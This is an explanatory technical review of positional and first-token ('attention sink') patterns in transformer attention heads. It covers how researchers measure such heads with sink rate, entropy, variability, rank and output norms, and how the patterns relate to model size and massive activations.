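# Positional and trivial attention patterns in deep transformer layers, and how they change with model size

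## What attention heads do and what counts as a trivial pattern

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Most are transformers, in which information passes between tokens only through attention heads. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, which determine where the head takes information from. In some heads, the weights depend closely on the text and link, for example, a closing bracket to its opening one. Many others put most of their weight in the same place regardless of the text, usually on the first token, and such heads seem especially common beyond the first few layers. Researchers disagree about why this happens, whether it grows with model size, and whether these heads do anything useful.

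### From tokens to attention weights

A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many models also put a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence or BOS token, in front of the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing a set of attention heads, which run in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and point out that the heads in a layer contribute to it independently. A head that adds a vector close to zero therefore leaves the stream almost unchanged.

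To get its weights, a head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key is a score, large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i$$

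Here $d$ is the width of the head, which is the length of its query and key vectors. The zeros for $j > i$ come from the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to anything after it. "Decoder-only" transformers, the usual kind in language models, have this mask in every layer. The table $A$ is the head's attention pattern. It has one row for each reading token, and each row sums to one. The first row has a single nonzero entry, which always equals one, because the first token can attend only to itself.

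The head then computes the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to token $i$'s residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the attention pattern determines which tokens information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what information moves. The pattern alone therefore cannot show how much a head contributes, because even a weight of 0.95 on a token with a tiny value vector adds very little.

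### How position enters

Nothing in the formula so far refers to word order, apart from the mask. Older models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 add a learned vector for each position to the token's vector before the first layer. Newer ones, Llama 3 and Gemma among them, mostly use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. The rotations partly cancel in the dot product, and the score becomes

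$$q_i^\top R^{\,j-i} k_j$$

where $R$ is a rotation by one token's worth of angle. Only the offset $j - i$ appears. $R$ treats the vector as a set of coordinate pairs, each turning at its own speed: one radian per token for the fastest pair, roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian for the slowest in the standard setting.

This gives a head an easy way to ignore the text. Suppose the key is the same vector $k$ for every token, and the query is always $R^{-1}k$. The score is then $k^\top R^{\,j-i+1} k$, which peaks at $j = i - 1$, the previous token, whatever the tokens are. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues proved in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) that this construction can make the pattern arbitrarily sharp on texts up to a given length. They found heads in Google's Gemma 7B that closely resemble it and rely on the fastest-turning pairs. They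 also proved that a head with no position encoding cannot produce such a pattern, using a counterexample with repeated tokens, which such a head cannot tell apart.

GPT-2 produces a similar result through a different mechanism. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) examined one head whose attention weights decrease with distance. The head's query vectors were nearly identical for every token except the first, and a few coordinates of the key vectors produced the decrease.

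### The patterns on one sentence

The text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" has ten tokens, numbered 0 to 9, counting a BOS token at the front and one token for each word and the full stop. The table gives the attention row for the second "cat", at position 9, under idealised versions of six patterns.

| Pattern | Where the second "cat" puts its weight | Does the text matter? |
|---|---|---|
| First token | BOS, position 0 | no |
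| Self | "cat", position 9 | no |
| Previous token | "The", position 8 | no |
| Local band | "the mat. The cat", positions 5 to 9 | no, if the weights inside the band are fixed |
| Even spread | one tenth on each of the ten tokens | no |
| Induction | "sat", position 3 | yes |

The patterns in the first five rows can be predicted from token positions alone, so they are positional. They also count as trivial because they hardly vary with the text. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) shows clear cases in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In the first layer, one head attends mainly to the current token and another spreads its weight almost evenly. In a higher layer, a head attends to the previous token with almost no variation between sentences. The local band is a looser category. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) counts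 attention within a window of five tokens, but even when a head attends only within that window, its weights can still depend on the content of those tokens.

The induction row depends on the words. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties, tested on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output raises the predicted probability of the token it attends to. Here "sat" followed the earlier "cat", so the head attends to "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

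The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the lower layer writes some information about the preceding token into each position, so the stream at "sat" contains information about "cat". In the higher layer, the query from the second "cat" matches that information. Although the lower head's pattern is trivial, the induction head in the higher layer fails without it.

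Retrieval heads copy from much further back. Suppose a prompt opens with the sentence about the cat, continues for thousands of tokens about other things, and then asks where the cat sat. While the model is producing "mat", a retrieval head puts its largest weight on the "mat" near the start. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) define a retrieval head as one that puts the most weight on a token that lies inside the passage answering the question and is identical to the token the model is generating. They found retrieval heads in every model they examined, making up roughly one head in twenty.

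Real heads mix these patterns. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) pooled all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B over passages from novels and excluded the attention weight on first tokens and other attention sinks. Of the remaining weight, 7.2 percent went to the query token itself, 8.1 percent to the previous token and 18.4 percent to content words at least 65 tokens back.

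### Two senses of "positional"

A positional attention head can have a fixed absolute target or a fixed relative one. A head that always attends to the first token has an absolute target, position 0. A head that always attends one token back has a relative target, whose absolute position shifts with the current token. At the end of a 2,000-token text, the first head attends 1,999 tokens back and the second attends one token back. Average attention distance would put them at opposite ends of the scale, though neither head's target depends on the content of the text.

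Relative patterns and first-token attention also have different origins. Rotary encoding supplies offsets directly, which suits relative patterns, but nothing in its formula marks position 0. The causal mask distinguishes the first token, since only that token is limited to attending to itself. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) traces first-token attention to this structure and finds that it does not require the token to carry any meaning.

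A head whose attention weights are trivial because they always target the same absolute position can still produce output that depends on the text. Llama and Mistral models place the same BOS token at position 0, so heads that attend there pass on much the same signal for every prompt. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) examined a Qwen model in which position 0 instead holds the first token of the prompt's text. For two heads in layer 5, the identity of that token explained 91 and 86 percent of the variance along the main direction of each head's output.

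*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that heads also focus their attention on full stops, newlines and other tokens with little meaning. This pattern is not strictly positional, because the location of a full stop depends on the text. Such a head may still do as little as one that focuses on the first token, but counts restricted to position 0 miss it.

### Why the weight has to go somewhere

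Each row of the pattern sums to one because the softmax divides by the total. Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the weights, because the exponential turns that amount into a common factor, which cancels in the division. Low scores across the whole row therefore can't indicate that no token matches. If all ten scores in the example are equally low, each token still gets a weight of one tenth, and the head writes the average of the ten value vectors into the stream.

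The alternative is to give one harmless token a higher score than the rest. If its score is 5 higher than those of nine equal competitors, that token gets $e^5/(e^5 + 9)$, or 94 percent, of the weight. If its value vector is small, the head's output is small too. Longer texts require a larger lead. Among 2,000 tokens, a lead of 5 gives the token only 7 percent of the weight, and it needs a lead of about 10.4 to get 94 percent.

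In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, an induction head that finds no earlier copy of the current token attends to the marker at the start and does nothing. They note that value vectors at such resting positions tend to be small. The softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 proposal by Miller to remove this constraint by adding a constant to the denominator, which would let all of the weights approach zero together.

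Vig described the resting behaviour in 2019. When he ran GPT-2 small on "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", many heads put all their attention on the first token, "The". He called this a null pattern and suggested that it appears when the linguistic property a head responds to is absent from the text. He also wondered whether a model might benefit from a dedicated null position. Vig and Belinkov then found that, across Wikipedia sentences, 57 percent of all attention went to the first token on average, and more than 97 percent for some heads. They treated this attention as uninformative and removed it before analysing the rest. Later work uses the term "attention sink" for a token that receives this much attention but carries little information.

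If Vig's explanation is right, a head that shows a null pattern on one text may not show it on others. Some evidence supports this. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to an apostrophe when one comes immediately before the current token and to BOS otherwise. On a text without apostrophes, it would look like a pure first-token head. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads also attend mostly to the first token when the model fails to find the answer and makes one up. The number of heads that look trivial must therefore depend partly on the texts a study uses, as well as on the threshold it sets.

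### What "model size" bundles together

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the learned numbers in its matrices. Several other things change along with that number, as in Meta's Llama 3.1 family. The figures are taken from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) or calculated from it by multiplication and division.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 80 | 126 |
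| Heads per layer | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Heads in total | 1,024 | 5,120 | 16,128 |
| Length of a token's vector | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Width of one head | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Heads sharing each set of keys and values | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00015 | 0.00008 |

From the smallest model to the largest, parameters grow about fiftyfold, while layers and heads per layer each grow about fourfold. Head width stays the same, so this family offers no evidence about the effect of wider heads. Meta trained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 39 per parameter, and the 8B model on about 15 trillion, close to 1,900 per parameter. The learning rate, which controls the size of training steps, falls by nearly a factor of four. This matters because *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found weaker first-token attention in small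 models trained with lower learning rates. Any of these changes, or several that partly offset one another, could explain a difference between the 8B and 405B models.

The share of non-trivial heads can also fall as models grow, even while their number rises. If four fifths of the heads in the 405B model were trivial, the remaining fifth would still be more than 3,200 heads, three times as many as the 8B model has in total.

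### Three claims

One claim in this literature is that, within a single model, trivial patterns become more common from the lower layers to the higher ones. The two senses of "positional" have to be kept separate here, because relative patterns and first-token patterns may well change differently with depth. In GPT-2, Vig saw many same-token and previous-token heads in the first layers, while he and Belinkov found that those layers give the first token little attention.

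Another claim is that larger models have a greater share of trivial heads. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) predict this from a mathematical argument about how attention blends the representations of different tokens, and report supporting measurements from Llama 3.1. Gu and colleagues found a clear trend with size in only one of five model families. Depth alone could produce such a trend. If only the first three layers of any model were free of trivial patterns, those layers would make up 9 percent of a 32-layer model and 2 percent of a 126-layer one, so the trivial share would rise with size even though no layer behaved differently.

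The third claim, that heads with trivial patterns do nothing useful, does not follow from the other two. Attention patterns alone cannot show whether it is true, because the previous-token head that makes induction possible has a trivial pattern, and a head that is inactive on one text may be active on another. Testing the claim requires deleting a head's output or fixing its pattern, then measuring how much worse the model's predictions become.

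## How attention structure is measured

Researchers compare the thousands of heads in a large model by reducing each attention pattern to a single number. Each measure discards different information, so a head can count as trivial by one but not by another.

### Weight on the first token

The most common measure is the average weight that a head gives to the token at position 0 over a text of $T$ tokens:

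$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} A_{i0}$$

Gu and colleagues turn this into a figure for a whole model. They choose a threshold $\epsilon$ and calculate the percentage of heads whose average exceeds it, the sink rate:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{100}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\left[\alpha^{(l,h)} > \epsilon\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and the bracketed term equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise.

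The average attention to the first token can never fall below $1/T$ in a sequence of $T$ tokens, because the first token's attention weight on itself is always one. With 64 tokens, this minimum is 0.016 and hardly matters. With four tokens, it is 0.25, so a head passes a threshold of 0.3 if the other three tokens place, on average, more than about 7 percent of their attention on the first.

Length also matters because later tokens have more places to attend to. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, especially at high thresholds. They concede that no principle determines the right threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is strict but not very sensitive to length, and they fixed $T$ at 64 to keep comparisons fair.

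The sink rate doesn't show how close heads are to the threshold. If every head in a model averages 0.29, the sink rate is zero, and if every head averages 0.31, it is 100%. It also measures only attention to position 0. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) plotted attention in several models and found that Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink, while OLMo-2 7B uses two sink tokens.

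The choice of text can even remove the sink. When Gu and colleagues fed Mistral and Llama models a single repeated token, the sink rate dropped to zero. Every value vector in such a text is the same, so every weighted average of them is too, and nothing distinguishes the first token from the rest. A sink rate of zero here does not mean that the heads are responding to content.

### Spread, distance and variation between texts

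Entropy measures how widely a row spreads its weight:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$$

The entropy of attention row $i$ is zero when all the weight is on one token and reaches its maximum, $\ln(i+1)$, when the weight is spread evenly. Entropy doesn't depend on which token receives the weight, so a head that attends only to the first token and a head that attends only to the previous token both score zero. Because the maximum rises from row to row, averages from texts of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

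Vig and Belinkov removed first-token attention before calculating entropy and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. They excluded rows with more than 90 percent of their attention on the first token, because the small remainder would have had too much influence. Removing the first token can change the entropy a great deal. If a row gives 0.8 to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, its entropy is 0.94, compared with a maximum of 2.30 for ten tokens. Without the first token, its entropy is 2.20, the maximum for nine.

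Mean attention distance is the average number of tokens that a head looks back, weighted by attention:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(i-j)}{\sum_i \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}}$$

On a text of $T$ tokens, a head that attends only to the first token has a mean attention distance of $(T-1)/2$. A head that spreads its attention evenly has half that, and a previous-token head has just under 1. A layer full of inactive heads, which put most of their weight on the first token, therefore appears to specialise in long-range connections unless researchers remove that weight, as Vig and Belinkov did. The average also doesn't distinguish a head that splits its weight evenly between the current token and one 20 tokens back from a head that always attends 10 tokens back.

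Neither measure compares one text with another. Vig and Belinkov's attention variability does:

$$V = \frac{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \left|A_{ij}(x) - \bar{A}_{ij}\right|}{2 \sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}(x)}$$

The sum over $x$ runs over texts, and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the mean weight from position $i$ to position $j$ across those texts. The score lies between 0 and 1, and any fixed pattern scores 0, whether it targets an absolute or a relative position. A previous-token head in GPT-2 small scored 0.004.

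That head shows why a separate test for position is useful. Of all 144 heads, it had the highest share of attention linking grammatically related words, 42 percent. But in Vig and Belinkov's corpus, 42 percent of words are grammatically related to the word before them, so a head that always attends to the previous token would get the same score.

Measuring variability requires many examples of each pair of positions, so Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence. They also filtered out attention to the first token, so a head with 97 percent of its attention there is scored only on the other 3 percent, and a head with all of its attention there has no defined score.

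### Approximate rank

A matrix has rank one when all its rows are multiples of a single row. Attention matrices are rarely this simple, so Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Collapses*, use an approximate version. It relies on the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the matrix, whose squares add up to the sum of its squared entries. If a few of them account for most of that sum, a matrix of low rank can closely approximate the original. The approximate rank is

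$$k^* = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} \sigma_i^2} \ge 0.90\right\}$$

Sanyal and colleagues averaged this over 100 sequences of 100 tokens for each head. They then gave each layer the score of its highest-ranking head.

Under a causal mask, an attention matrix has a rank of exactly one only if every token puts all its weight on the first. The first row is always $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, and in a rank-one matrix every other row is a multiple of it. Since each row sums to one, all the rows must be identical. Attention spread evenly over the visible tokens doesn't have rank one, because each row averages over a different number of tokens.

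An approximate rank of one is much less specific. A row with all its weight on one token has a squared size of 1, while a row spread evenly over 100 tokens has a squared size of 0.01, so diffuse rows have little effect on the approximate rank. If the first 50 rows of a 100-token pattern attend only to the first token and the other 50 spread their weight evenly, the approximate rank is still one.

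A head can have high rank even if its attention depends only on position. In a previous-token pattern, nearly every token attends to a different position. For 100 tokens, the squared singular values are one 2 and ninety-eight 1s, so it takes 89 of them to reach 90 percent of their sum. A head that always attends to the current token, which is also a purely positional pattern, gets the highest possible score of 90.

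Sanyal and colleagues also count how many columns are needed to account for 90 percent of the sum of the attention matrix's squared entries, and average that count over heads. A count of one means that nearly all rows concentrate on the same token. This measure detects a sink at position 3 as easily as one at position 0.

### Matching heads to named patterns

A selectivity ratio tests a head for a particular pattern. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, takes the attention from one query position to a set of target positions and compares it with a uniform baseline:

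$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of target positions. Xu uses six kinds of target: the first token, the current token, the previous token, tokens two to five back, an earlier copy of the current token, and the token after such a copy. A head belongs to the class with the highest ratio, if that ratio is at least 30.

The formula doesn't match all the published numbers. With one target in a 256-token text, the ratio cannot exceed 255, but Xu reports a ratio of 27,776 for a previous-token head. The large figures presumably come from a calculation like the one Xu uses elsewhere in the paper, which divides by the attention measured at other positions and has no such limit. Under that calculation, a head with 99 percent of its weight on the target scores about 25,000, and one with 99.9 percent scores about 255,000.

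The threshold ratio of 30 requires about 12 percent of the weight with the uniform baseline and 11 percent with the measured one. Xu's "first-token" class is therefore much easier to qualify for than the class of sink heads at a threshold of 0.3.

Labels based on a single query position are also somewhat unstable. When Xu repeated the classification at five positions in a 124-million-parameter model, 11 of 14 current-token heads and 7 of 9 previous-token heads kept their labels.

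Another approach classifies all of a head's attention instead of testing for one target. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* assigns attention weight to one of twelve operations, according to where the attended token lies. It first sets aside sinks, which it defines as the BOS token, the first 64 positions, newlines, and any token that receives more than 5 percent of the attention in the 2,048-token window. A head counts as abstaining on a query if at least 90 percent of its weight goes to these tokens. One drawback is that a head retrieving a fact from the opening sentence would also count as abstaining.

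Broader categories make heads appear more specialised. With twelve operations as categories, only one of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads was close to pure. When the study merged the operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local heads, though their attention had not changed.

### Weights alone can mislead

All the measures so far use only the attention weights and ignore the value vectors, so they don't show how much each token contributes to the output. Suppose an ordinary token's value vector has length 1 and the sink's has length 0.1. A weight of 0.9 on the sink then contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on an ordinary token contributes a longer one, of length 0.1.

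This happens in real models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vector at the sink was typically 5 to 30 percent as long as others in the same head, depending on the model. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) had already found the effect in BERT, an older Google model that reads text in both directions. BERT's heads gave large weights to punctuation and to the markers that open and separate its inputs, but the contributions of these tokens, measured as each weight times the length of the transformed vector, were generally small.

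Direction matters as well as length, since vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors:

$$c_{ij} = A_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

Here $\tilde{v}_j$ is the value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix, and $o_i$ is the sum that it contributes to, taken over one head or the whole layer. The contributions to $o_i$ add up to one, and a negative value means that the token's vector points against the overall output.

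In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 8 percent of the variation in the first token's contribution, compared with 45 percent for other tokens. Cunningham and Cirone also tested the measure in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by blanking out the tokens it ranked highest or lowest. The measure predicted the effect on the models' output better than attention weight did, though the main test left out sink tokens.

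A simpler option is to measure the length of the head's output, averaged over tokens:

$$\text{average output norm} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \Big\lVert \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j \Big\rVert$$

Cunningham and Cirone found that a head's output is shortest before the sink takes all the attention weight. The sink's value vector points slightly away from the others, so a mixture of the two can partly cancel and be shorter than the sink's vector alone. First-token weight is therefore an unreliable guide even to how small a head's output is.

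A head can also have a large output that never changes. To detect this, Xu collects a head's outputs at one query position over many texts, stacks them in a matrix, and calculates the participation ratio:

$$PR = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_m \sigma_m^2}$$

The ratio is close to 1 if the output points in the same direction for every text, and it rises as the outputs spread over more directions.

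None of these quantities directly measures how much the model depends on a head. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measured how strongly certain marker tokens attended to their own names. Across 448 heads, this attention had a rank correlation of only 0.01 with the effect of replacing each head's output with its average.

### Four patterns scored by every measure

Take the four-token text "red blue green red", without a BOS token. One head always attends to the first token, one attends to the previous token, and one spreads its weight evenly. The fourth is an induction head. At the second "red" it attends to "blue", which followed the earlier "red", and everywhere else it rests on the first token. The patterns are, in that order:

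$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix} \quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\\frac12&\frac12&0&0\\\frac13&\frac13&\frac13&0\\\frac14&\frac14&\frac14&\frac14\end{pmatrix} \quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Measuring variability requires a second text. We use "green red blue red", in which the induction head's target moves from position 1 to position 2. For the output norms, we assume that the value vector at position 0 has length 0.1, the others have length 1, and all are at right angles to one another.

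| Measure | First token | Previous token | Even spread | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average first-token weight | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Sink head at threshold 0.3? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Average row entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Mean attention distance | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Variability over both texts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Approximate rank | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Columns holding 90 percent | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
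| Highest selectivity in last row (uniform baseline) | 3, first token | 3, previous token | 0.75, no preference | 3, induction |
| Main operation, leaving out position 0 | none | previous token, 100% | current token, 57% | induction, 100% |
| Average output norm | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Output norm at last token | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

All four heads count as sink heads because the text is so short. On a 64-token text, the previous-token head's average first-token weight would be 0.03 and the even head's 0.07, both far below the threshold. Their attention distances, which are tied here, would be 0.98 and 15.75 respectively.

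Other problems would remain on longer texts. Entropy is zero for the first-token, previous-token and induction heads, so it cannot distinguish them. Approximate rank places the previous-token head above the induction head, although only the induction head's attention depends on the words. Average output norm gives the same ordering, because an induction head that is inactive most of the time usually has a small output.

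Variability is the only measure that isolates the content-dependent head without a list of targets to check. The head's variability score is only 0.125 because three of the four rows are identical in both texts. Filtering out first-token attention, as Vig and Belinkov do, raises the score to 0.5.

### Subtracting the effect of position

Many heads respond to both position and content. One way to separate the two is to calculate the average attention at each offset and study what remains:

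$$B_{ij}(x) = A_{ij}(x) - \bar{A}_{i-j}$$

Here $\bar{A}_{p}$ is the average weight between all pairs of tokens $p$ positions apart, over all texts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) applied this method to models with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained on strings of hundreds of symbols generated by the nested rules of artificial grammars. The raw weights depended mainly on distance, with some heads focused on short distances and others on long ones.

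The attention that remained after the subtraction was strongest towards symbols that end a grammatical unit and fell off sharply at their neighbours. Symbols at the end of one unit also attended more to the nearest ends of other units than to more distant ones. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that this second pattern might have been meaningless without the subtraction, since a head that attends more to nearby tokens will also attend more to nearby unit endings.

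The method removes relative positional patterns but not absolute ones. If a head puts all its attention on the first of 100 tokens, just one of the 50 pairs at offset 50 has any weight, so the average at that offset is 0.02. Subtracting this average leaves 0.98 of the attention from position 50 to position 0, so a trivial pattern remains almost intact in the part that is supposed to be free of position. Vig and Belinkov's variability measure avoids this by taking a separate average for each pair of positions, but it needs much more data.

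GPT-2's design allows a different separation, made before the softmax. Because the model adds a position vector to each token's vector, a key in the first layer is approximately the sum of a positional part $p_j$ and a content part $c_j$. The exponential turns this sum into a product:

$$\exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot p_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot c_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

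Applying the softmax to the positional scores alone gives the head's positional kernel:

$$\kappa_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot p_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot p_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

This is the pattern that the query would produce if every token had the same content. In later layers, the average key at each position over several hundred texts can replace $p_j$. This works if the average content is the same at every position, because that content then adds the same amount to every score, which cancels in the softmax. The first token doesn't meet this condition, so the calculation should leave out the first few positions.

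GPT-2's kernels mostly have one of three shapes: a steep drop within a few tokens, a slow decline, or a nearly even spread. The quantity $1/\sum_j \kappa_j^2$ summarises the width and equals $m$ for a kernel spread evenly over $m$ tokens. The kernel alone does not show whether a head is trivial. Induction heads in GPT-2 small have nearly even kernels because they attend to matching content at any distance, but so does a head that averages the whole text.

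Rotary models don't allow this factorisation, because they have no separate position vector. For one pair of coordinates, the contribution to the score is

$$\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k_j \rVert \cos\big((j-i)\theta + \varphi\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the rotation per token and $\varphi$ is the angle between the unrotated query and key. The angle $\varphi$ depends on what the tokens say, so a change in content can shift the distance at which the score peaks. A kernel still exists for any particular query and key, but it describes the head as a whole only if it hardly changes from one key to another.

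*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) measures how a head's attention changes when parts of a text are swapped. The method divides the text into blocks and calculates the average attention to each one, then swaps two blocks and compares the averages before and after using cosine similarity. A head gets a high positional score if its attention stays at the same positions, and a high symbolic score if its attention moves with the swapped text. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) later used these scores to compare how small rotary transformers solve different tasks.

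Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can behave both positionally and symbolically on the same text only if it spreads its attention almost evenly. A head that spreads its attention evenly can therefore get a high symbolic score without distinguishing between tokens, so its positional and symbolic scores have to be read together.

### Six scores for inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared six simple ways to identify heads that might be inactive. Each calculates a score for a head and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. In the table, $o_i$ is the head's output at position $i$ before multiplication by the output matrix.

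| Score | Formula | Possibly inactive if |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight of first token | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i A_{i0}$ | above $\tau$ |
| Average row entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i H_i$ | below $\tau$ |
| First token's value norm | $\lVert v_0 \rVert$ | below $\tau$ |
| Average value norm | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert$ | below $\tau$ |
| Last token's output norm | $\lVert o_{T-1} \rVert$ | below $\tau$ |
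| Average output norm | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \lVert o_i \rVert$ | below $\tau$ |

Very high entropy was not counted as a sign of inactivity, because heads in early layers often spread their attention widely, and early layers tend to be important.

Each score also has a version divided by the average for all heads in the same layer, which makes twelve scores in total. This adjusts for typical vector lengths, which vary greatly with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value norm of 1.0 might be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. With the adjusted output norm, a threshold of 0.1 selects heads whose output norm is less than a tenth of the layer's average.

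To see whether the scores identify the same heads, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 100 educational web texts and set each threshold to select about 10 percent of heads. They measured overlap by intersection over union, the number of heads that both scores select divided by the number that at least one selects. The highest overlap was 0.58, between the last token's output norm and the average output norm. Two sets of equal size with this overlap share about 73 percent of their heads. The overlap between the two value-norm scores was only 0.47.

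First-token weight agreed with its layer-adjusted version on 61 percent of heads, but with every other score on less than 19 percent. A random selection of heads would reach about 10 percent. In this model, the heads that attend most to the first token are mostly different from the heads with the smallest outputs, and a count of one group is a poor estimate of the other.

### What a measurement needs to report

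A percentage of trivial heads is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the text used. In OLMo-2 7B Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found the first-token threshold that selects 15 percent of heads on each of three question sets. It was 0.077 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 0.109 on WinoGrande, which tests pronouns, and 0.265 on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. The thresholds for the layer-adjusted output norm varied less, staying between 0.435 and 0.473.

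The selected heads were also in different layers depending on the dataset. When selected by first-token weight, they were concentrated in later layers on MMLU, but on PIQA they included more than half the heads in layer 3. A claim about depth based on only one dataset could be misleading.

Some of this difference may come from prompt length. The MMLU prompts include five worked examples and run to about 3,000 tokens, while the PIQA prompts include none. Studies should therefore report sequence length and any random truncation, along with the kind of text.

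A report should also state whether a BOS token was present, because without one the token at position 0 varies from text to text. Gu and colleagues, for example, omitted the BOS token when they measured the small models they had trained.

The way scores are combined across heads can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that 31 heads in a layer have an approximate rank of 1 and the remaining head has a rank of 30. The layer's attention would appear varied if measured by the maximum rank, 30, but almost totally collapsed if measured by the mean, 1.9. Sanyal and colleagues use the maximum for rank and the mean for their column count, so the two results describe different aspects of a layer even when they come from the same attention matrices.

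## Mathematical and mechanistic explanations of first-token attention

In most large language models, first-token attention is weak in the earliest layers and then jumps within a single layer. The jump comes just after the first token's vector in the residual stream becomes extremely large. Researchers have traced how that large vector leads to heads that add almost nothing to the residual stream, but they agree less about why training produces this arrangement.

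### A massive activation on the first token

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. A number counts as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence, one layer's output in Llama-2-7B contains about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are massive. The largest is above 2,000, while the median is about 0.2. The massive activations are always in the same two of each token's 4,096 coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or newline. In Llama-2-13B they occur only on the first token.

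Massive activations appear abruptly. In Llama-2-7B they emerge in the output of the second layer, and the residual stream carries them almost unchanged to layer 30 of 32. They also depend very little on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141.

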